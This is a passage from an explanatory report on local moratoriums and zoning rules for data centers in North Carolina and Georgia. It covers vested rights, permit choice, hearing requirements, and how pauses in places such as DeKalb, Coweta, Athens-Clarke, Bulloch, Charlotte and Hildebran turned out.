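Canton's options depend largely on whether its current code allows data centers at the mill. If it does, the town would probably need Eric Spirtas's written consent to stop allowing them. Waynesville adopted its ban on mining and its limits on data centers in 2023, before the law changed, so Canton can't safely copy them. If Canton's current code doesn't allow data centers there, the town can decline to add them.

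The legislature strengthened landowners' position again in the 2026 budget, effective July 1. Permit choice now starts when an owner applies for a rezoning, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains. A company can therefore lock in the existing rules before it has designed a building.

The North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina’s 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use* describes several other changes. Landowners can skip the local appeals board and go straight to court, and trade groups can sue on behalf of their members. The deadline for challenging the text of a development rule, or the way a board adopted it, is now three years instead of one. If a local government violated vested rights or permit choice, a court must make it pay the winner's legal fees. Those fees alone could give a town of 4,400 people a reason to settle.

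An owner can also ask for a written interpretation of the local rules, which binds both sides unless a board or court overturns it. Eco TIP's suit shows how useful such an interpretation can be to a developer. Canton's pause covers permit applications, so it may not stop a company from asking whether the old code allows a data center at the mill.

### Where Georgia counties get the power

According to Compute Law Blog, the Georgia constitution gives counties and cities the power to plan and zone, and the state's Zoning Procedures Law sets the minimum steps they must follow. Savannah's moratorium ordinance cites both, along with the city's power to adopt a comprehensive plan and its general power to protect public health and safety. None of these specifically authorizes a pause on applications. The reasoning is that a government with the power to write zoning rules can also pause development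 for a reasonable time while it writes them.

The procedures law applies to "zoning decisions", such as rezoning a parcel, amending the text of the code or granting a special use permit. The local government must publish a newspaper notice 15 to 45 days before the hearing.

That definition doesn't mention moratoriums. But a pause that makes staff refuse applications the code would otherwise allow looks a lot like a temporary amendment, so a cautious county attorney would want a hearing. However, 15 days' public notice also gives developers a reason to apply before the pause begins.

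A short first pause like Walker County's solves this problem because 30 days is enough to publish the notice, wait 15 days and hold the hearing. This probably explains why Cherokee County, Georgia, and the city of Milton, both north of Atlanta, started with 30 days and then held hearings. The law doesn't set 30 days as a limit.

Other counties have been less careful. WSB-TV reported that Troup County's commissioners took up their 90-day pause as an item added to the agenda. *Georgia Moratoria* reports that the county later advertised a hearing on extending it. Bulloch County held a hearing on May 5, 2026, and extended its pause to the end of the year the same day, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026).

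Lowndes County's commissioners adopted their pause only four days after the county announced they would consider one. Unless the county had published an earlier notice, a developer could have argued that the pause was void. It is unclear whether a Georgia court would have agreed.

Georgia has no statutory maximum for a pause either. *Georgia Moratoria* lists initial pauses of 60 days in Polk County and 12 months in Thomas County. DeKalb County extended its 2025 pause to September 30, 2026, according to Thompson Hine, and Marietta's is due to last almost 18 months. These examples don't establish how long a pause a court would accept. A judge would probably consider whether officials were using the time to write rules. Cobb County published a draft in September, so its one-year pause should be easier to defend than one that a county keeps extending without a draft.

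### Could Lowndes County pause the Coleman Road project?

Georgia's rules on vested rights come mostly from court decisions. In general, an owner who files a proper permit application can have it judged under the rules in force when they filed. An owner who hasn't filed may still gain a vested right by spending a substantial amount in good faith, relying on the existing zoning and officials' assurances that a permit will follow. Zoning by itself usually isn't enough, because counties can change it.

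By that standard, Lowndes County could probably apply its 60-day pause to the Coleman Road land. The land already had suitable zoning, but the county had no application to judge under the old rules.

Landowner Pope Langdale and DC BLOX could argue that the rezoning was an assurance, since commissioners had discussed a data center the day before they approved it. But the written request described only a warehouse-type campus. In March 2026 the county stated publicly that the commissioners hadn't decided whether to allow data centers, so any money the two spent after that would be a weak basis for a claim. Earlier spending might help them more, but neither has disclosed how much it spent.

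The bigger legal risk for the county was the 45-day gap between the end of the pause and the planned vote, because a complete application filed during the gap could be held only to the old standards. If nobody files before the new ordinance takes effect, its limits on sound, water and height should apply to Coleman Road as they would to any other site.

North Carolina gives landowners more protection than Georgia does when a county wants to take data centers off the list of permitted uses for their land. A North Carolina county needs the owner's written consent. Georgia's zoning procedures law requires notice and a hearing, but not the owner's consent.

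### Attempts to override local governments

In 2026, neither state took away local control over where data centers go. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted pauses since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, and legislators left those pauses in place.

North Carolina's main bill, Senate Bill 730, would have barred local governments from offering incentives to data centers, according to WHQR's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026). It would also have required a site assessment for data centers of 100 megawatts or more, and local governments could have made it cover groundwater, air quality, farmland and historic sites, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Daily Bulletin* (2026). Local governments would then have used the assessment to judge whether a project met their noise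 and zoning rules. The House passed the bill, but it has been stuck in the Senate Rules Committee since June 8.

House Bill 1189 would instead have limited local governments' power to approve data centers. It proposed a statewide moratorium on permits for data centers of 100 megawatts or more from August 2026 to August 2028, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)*. The bill never left the House Rules Committee. *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Taylor, 2026) reports that activists and local leaders there called again for a statewide pause in late October, and that organizers said theirs was the sixth county to do so.

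Frank Lay, Clyde's mayor pro tem, feared that the legislature would stop towns from regulating data centers at all. It hasn't, but the down-zoning law and the 2026 budget have a similar effect on some sites. They apply to every kind of development, so they have attracted much less attention than a data center bill would.

Georgia's legislators also considered statewide moratoriums in 2026 and passed none. Removing local control would be harder there than in North Carolina, because Georgia's counties and cities get their zoning power from the state constitution.

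The federal government has put more effort into overriding state laws on AI itself. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to replace many of those laws, but excluded state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

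## What happened when other local pauses ran out?

Many local pauses reach their end date before officials have adopted new rules. In Georgia, Coweta and Athens-Clarke counties did finish their new rules. DeKalb County's commissioners rejected the rules their staff had written and kept extending the pause. Bulloch County's commissioners split over a permanent ban.

### Coweta and Athens-Clarke adopted rules

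Commissioners in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, began a pause in May 2025 with two large projects in mind. They had approved one, Project Peach, on April 16 with more than two dozen conditions. The developer of the other, the $17 billion Project Sail, had been seeking approval since January. Commissioner John Reidelbach said "we don't have our ducks in a row", WSB-TV reported. Another commissioner, Bill McKenzie, did not oppose data centers but wanted them in industrial areas. The commissioners voted unanimously to take no new proposals until November 3, or until they adopted an ordinance.

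The county attorney told the commissioners that staff could use the time to set minimum standards. With those standards in the code, the board wouldn't have to negotiate basic protections for each new project, as it had just done for Project Peach.

The commissioners adopted the ordinance 4 to 1, according to WSB Radio's *Coweta County approves new data center guidelines after months of debate*. The final version requires a 300-foot buffer and allows buildings up to 70 feet tall, 10 feet more than before. One resident, Jimmy Newman, objected that only the length of a football field would separate homes from very large buildings. Another, Tim Ryan, doubted that the county needed an ordinance, because no two data centers are alike. The commissioners will still judge each proposal individually, which partly addresses Ryan's point.

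Cobb County's draft would require the same 300-foot distance from homes, though only 200 feet of it would have to stay natural. The draft limits building height to 50 feet. Coweta allows taller buildings, and height is what neighbors would notice most.

Athens-Clarke County worked faster. Its pause began in December 2025, and on March 3, 2026, the commissioners extended it to June 5. They adopted rules on April 7, almost two months before that deadline. By then residents had attended more than 10 hours of meetings on the subject. The rules require closed-loop cooling, and any data center above 5 megawatts must have on-site clean energy, such as solar or wind, Grady Newsource reported.

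The energy rule is unusual, and its effect depends on how much power a data center must generate on site. If the county sets no minimum, a few rooftop solar panels would satisfy it. The rule also conflicts with Cobb's draft, which would require a data center to get all its electricity from off site except in an emergency, so a 6-megawatt data center that complied in Athens would violate Cobb's draft as written.

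The Athens commissioners weren't satisfied with what they had adopted, and on the same day they asked the planning commission to draft limits on the size and clustering of data centers, a requirement for community benefits, and a plan for closing each site. They also wanted every data center to be at least 500 feet from any property line. Under that rule, a square lot would have to be larger than about 23 acres, with sides of more than 1,000 feet, to fit any building.

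Adopting the easier rules first was sensible, since the county would have some rules in its code if the second round took longer than planned. But a developer could apply between the two rounds and have to meet only the first set.

### DeKalb's commissioners rejected their staff's rules

DeKalb County, just east of Atlanta, has had a pause since July 2025. In December, Commissioner Ted Terry asked for another 12 months to allow an independent study of the effects on health and the environment. That motion failed 3 to 4, and the board then unanimously extended the pause to June 23, 2026, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025).

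The commissioners had the same argument again on June 9. Terry wanted a year and Commissioner Michelle Long Spears wanted nine months. The county attorney advised the board to listen to the planning staff about how much time they needed, and the commissioners settled on 100 days, to September 30, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026).

By then, staff were on their fourth draft. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* would have required a special land use permit for data centers above 20,000 square feet and allowed smaller ones on industrial land by right. It would have barred the biggest campuses from disturbing more than a million square feet of land, about 23 acres. Developers would have had to submit studies of noise, water, energy, lighting, sewers and transmission lines.

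On June 23 the commissioners voted 5 to 2 to put off a decision until August 11, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Later that day, Commissioners Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick moved to reconsider, and the board unanimously rejected the draft. Davis Johnson said the public wanted it rejected and so did she. Patrick gave no explanation, according to Williams's *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (2026).

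### Why opponents fought the regulations

Many of the residents who campaigned against the rules wanted no data centers at all, and the rules would have given developers a way to get one approved. In December, some had scolded the commissioners for considering regulation instead of a ban, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. In June, at least a dozen people spoke against the draft and nobody spoke for it. "We do not want data centers in DeKalb County, period," Gina Mangham told the board.

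The pause was giving these residents what they wanted, at least for a while, and adopting rules would have removed the main reason to keep it.

Others said the draft was too weak to protect them, but it was stricter than Cobb's in at least two ways. It would have kept data centers at least 500 feet from residential land, compared with Cobb's 300, though the distance could fall to 300 feet where a highway or major road ran along the property line. It also called for noise measurements on two scales, one of which gives more weight to the low hum that dB(A) mostly filters out.

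Residents also complained that they hadn't had time to read the draft, which the county had published less than a week earlier. They could hardly be expected to know what it offered them when reporters and county staff described its main protection differently. Williams and WABE both reported that the new version required 750 feet between data centers and homes, but the county's summary gives 500 feet for residential land and 750 for parks and trails.

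Commissioner LaDena Bolton made the best argument for the draft, saying that data centers "do not exist in our code" and that the county had to define them before it could refuse them. If the pause ended without new rules, the old code would apply, and the commissioners might not get a vote. Rejecting the draft therefore helps opponents only while the board keeps extending the pause.

That may not be possible forever. According to Prism DeKalb (2025), a local blog, Terry told a community meeting in December that the county didn't believe it could impose a permanent moratorium. Terry, who has pushed for stronger rules than most of the board, favored a 500-foot buffer and a special permit for data centers of every size. The rejected draft came fairly close to that, so opponents may have turned down most of what they could realistically get.

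### DeKalb's pause after September 30

In July, the commissioners voted 6 to 1 to extend the pause, which was due to end on September 30, through March 2027. Terry cast the only vote against, according to WABE's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium to 2027 amid regulatory debate*. He still wanted a pause, but he objected to putting the county's chief executive, an elected official who runs its administration, in charge of the impact study. Residents had asked for an independent study.

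By early December the board apparently hadn't taken up a new draft. The pause will have lasted about 20 months by the end of March, after nine public hearings and four versions of the rules. A developer who sued could argue that the county had finished its rules in June 2026 and chose not to adopt them. The county could answer that it needed the impact study first, but that answer will be much weaker if the study isn't finished by March.

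DeKalb's delays are unusual mainly because its commissioners had a complete draft to vote on. Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, still had no data center ordinance in August 2026, when its commissioners voted unanimously to more than double the length of its pause, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). Rockdale County, where DC BLOX has announced a campus, extended its pause to September 8 while it rewrote its development laws, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*. Marietta's council considered a proposal in November to lift its pause and adopt rules, according to WSB Radio's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026), but it extended the pause through 2027.

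### Bulloch County and the argument over bans

Bulloch County's commissioners came closer to a permanent ban. On May 5, 2026, they extended their pause to the end of the year and voted 5 to 0 to start work on a zoning amendment that would ban data centers. The Statesboro Herald reported that Frank Davis, a resident who spoke at the hearing, wanted more time for study but wasn't asking for a ban.

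The commissioners put off the amendment on August 4. On September 1 it failed 4 to 3, with the chairman, David Bennett, breaking the tie. The board had been unanimous four months earlier. The commissioners decided to appoint a 21-citizen working group to study the subject, according to the Statesboro Herald.

On December 1, the Bulloch commissioners extended the pause by another six months. The vote was 3 to 0, with just enough commissioners present for a quorum, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). Nick Newkirk, who had brought the loudspeaker to the September meeting, was one of the three. Because half the board was absent, the vote is weak evidence of what the commissioners will do once they have the working group's advice.

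Some metro Atlanta cities have gone further. Fayetteville banned new data centers in April 2026, and another suburb apparently did the same in early October, judging by the headline of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta suburb considers, then bans data centers* (2026). The headline doesn't name the suburb, but it is probably not Fayetteville, whose ban was six months old by then. Without a name, it is unclear whether the ban followed a pause.

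Georgia officials seem unsure how far they can legally restrict data centers. Athens-Clarke commissioner Melissa Link asked the county attorney whether an outright ban was possible, and Grady Newsource described the answer as unclear. Terry's doubts in DeKalb were about an indefinite moratorium, which is legally different from removing a use from the zoning code. Residents who want no data centers would probably be happy with either.

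The City of Atlanta barred new data centers within half a mile of the Beltline and of MARTA transit stops in 2024 and tightened its rules the next year. Digital Realty, a data center company, is still trying to build near a transit stop, arguing that data centers inside the city serve a special purpose, according to Hansen (2026), in *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city*. Some neighbors doubt that they would benefit.

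### Charlotte's extension and Hildebran's late pause

Few of North Carolina's data center pauses have run out, because most began in 2026 and last a year. The older pauses in the western counties, which were mostly about crypto mining, led to new rules in some places and expired without them in others.

Charlotte is the largest city discussed here whose pause has reached an end date so far. The city had planned to propose code changes within the original five months but spent most of that time studying the issue. The World Resources Institute, a research organization, wrote a report on the effects of data centers but made no direct recommendations for Charlotte's rules. The city also held six public sessions and set up a task force. The task force was still working on its proposals when the council voted on October 26 to extend the pause to as late as October 18, 2027.

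The City of Charlotte says it plans to work with a consultant on detailed policy language during the extension, which could last 347 days, more than twice as long as the original pause. A renewal requires new facts or conditions. The city could cite the institute's report to show them, but a developer might reply that needing more time isn't a new fact.

The small town of Hildebran, in western North Carolina, did things in the opposite order. In March 2026 its planner told the council that somebody had asked about building a data center. That month the council unanimously adopted rules covering noise, vibration, generators, lighting and setbacks. The rules also require developers to get confirmation from the electric, water and sewer providers that there is enough capacity for existing customers.

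Council member Ben Honeycutt said at the time that a 2024 state law, presumably the one on down-zoning, prevented the town from banning the project. He described the rules as an attempt to discourage the company. Residents weren't reassured and spent the spring and summer asking for a moratorium. On August 24 the council unanimously adopted one for 12 months, according to The Paper's *Hildebran imposes 12-month data center moratorium after months of public concern*.

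Rules don't necessarily satisfy opponents, even when officials write them to keep data centers out. Residents objected to a draft in DeKalb and to rules already in force in Hildebran.

The pause may not delay the developer. DigiPower X, which owns about 40 acres near a large electrical switchyard in Hildebran, told investors ten days before the vote that it was still planning the site. It wants to open 75 megawatts there in 2029 and another 75 in 2030. If the pause ends on schedule in August 2027, the company will have more than a year before 2029 begins. The pause matters more if the council uses it to write stricter rules, since DigiPower X apparently hadn't filed an application that would lock in the current ones.

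### Did a pause stop any project?

No developer in these cases is known to have withdrawn or moved a project because of a pause. Several projects went ahead, mostly because officials had already approved them or received their applications, or because the pause didn't cover the land.

DeKalb's main test was a group of three proposed data centers in Ellenwood, in the south of the county, totaling 1,060,000 square feet. In November 2025 the commissioners postponed their vote on it to January 13, according to Prism DeKalb's *DeKalb County delays final vote on data-center rules* (2025). Developers still had several proposals for the southwestern part of the county in July 2026, according to Dukes's *DeKalb County data center freeze extended* (2026).

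| Project | Position when the pause began | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Project Peach, Coweta County | Approved a few weeks earlier | Approval came with conditions |
| Project Sail, Coweta County | Under review | Unclear |
| Three data centers in Ellenwood, DeKalb County | Proposed for unincorporated land | Vote deferred to January 2026, later outcome unclear |
| Prime Storage, Marietta | Application pending | Approved during the city's pause |
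| Burkhalter data center, Statesboro | On city land, outside Bulloch County's pause | Rezoned during the county's pause |
| Eco TIP West, Chatham County | Years of permits and spending | Exempted by a judge |
| DigiPower X, Hildebran | Land bought, no known application | Still planned for 2029 |

A county's pause may push developers into its cities, where they need only a city council's approval. The Statesboro project could be an example, but showing this would require evidence that the developer first looked at land in the county, and none has been found.

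A list of canceled projects also wouldn't prove that pauses work. Developers often drop plans because they can't get power, money or a tenant. Projects regularly leave Georgia Power's list of possible customers, which covers places with and without pauses. A developer who cancels during a pause might have canceled anyway. The public record could also miss a real effect, because it wouldn't include a developer who reads about a pause and never calls the county.

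Places that adopt pauses already differ from those that don't. Many have organized opponents, a developer who has already bought land, or both, and these could change what happens even without a pause. A handful of cases that made the news isn't enough to separate those influences from the effect of the pause. A more convincing study would match counties with similar land, transmission lines and taxes, some with pauses and some without, and follow every inquiry and application for several years.
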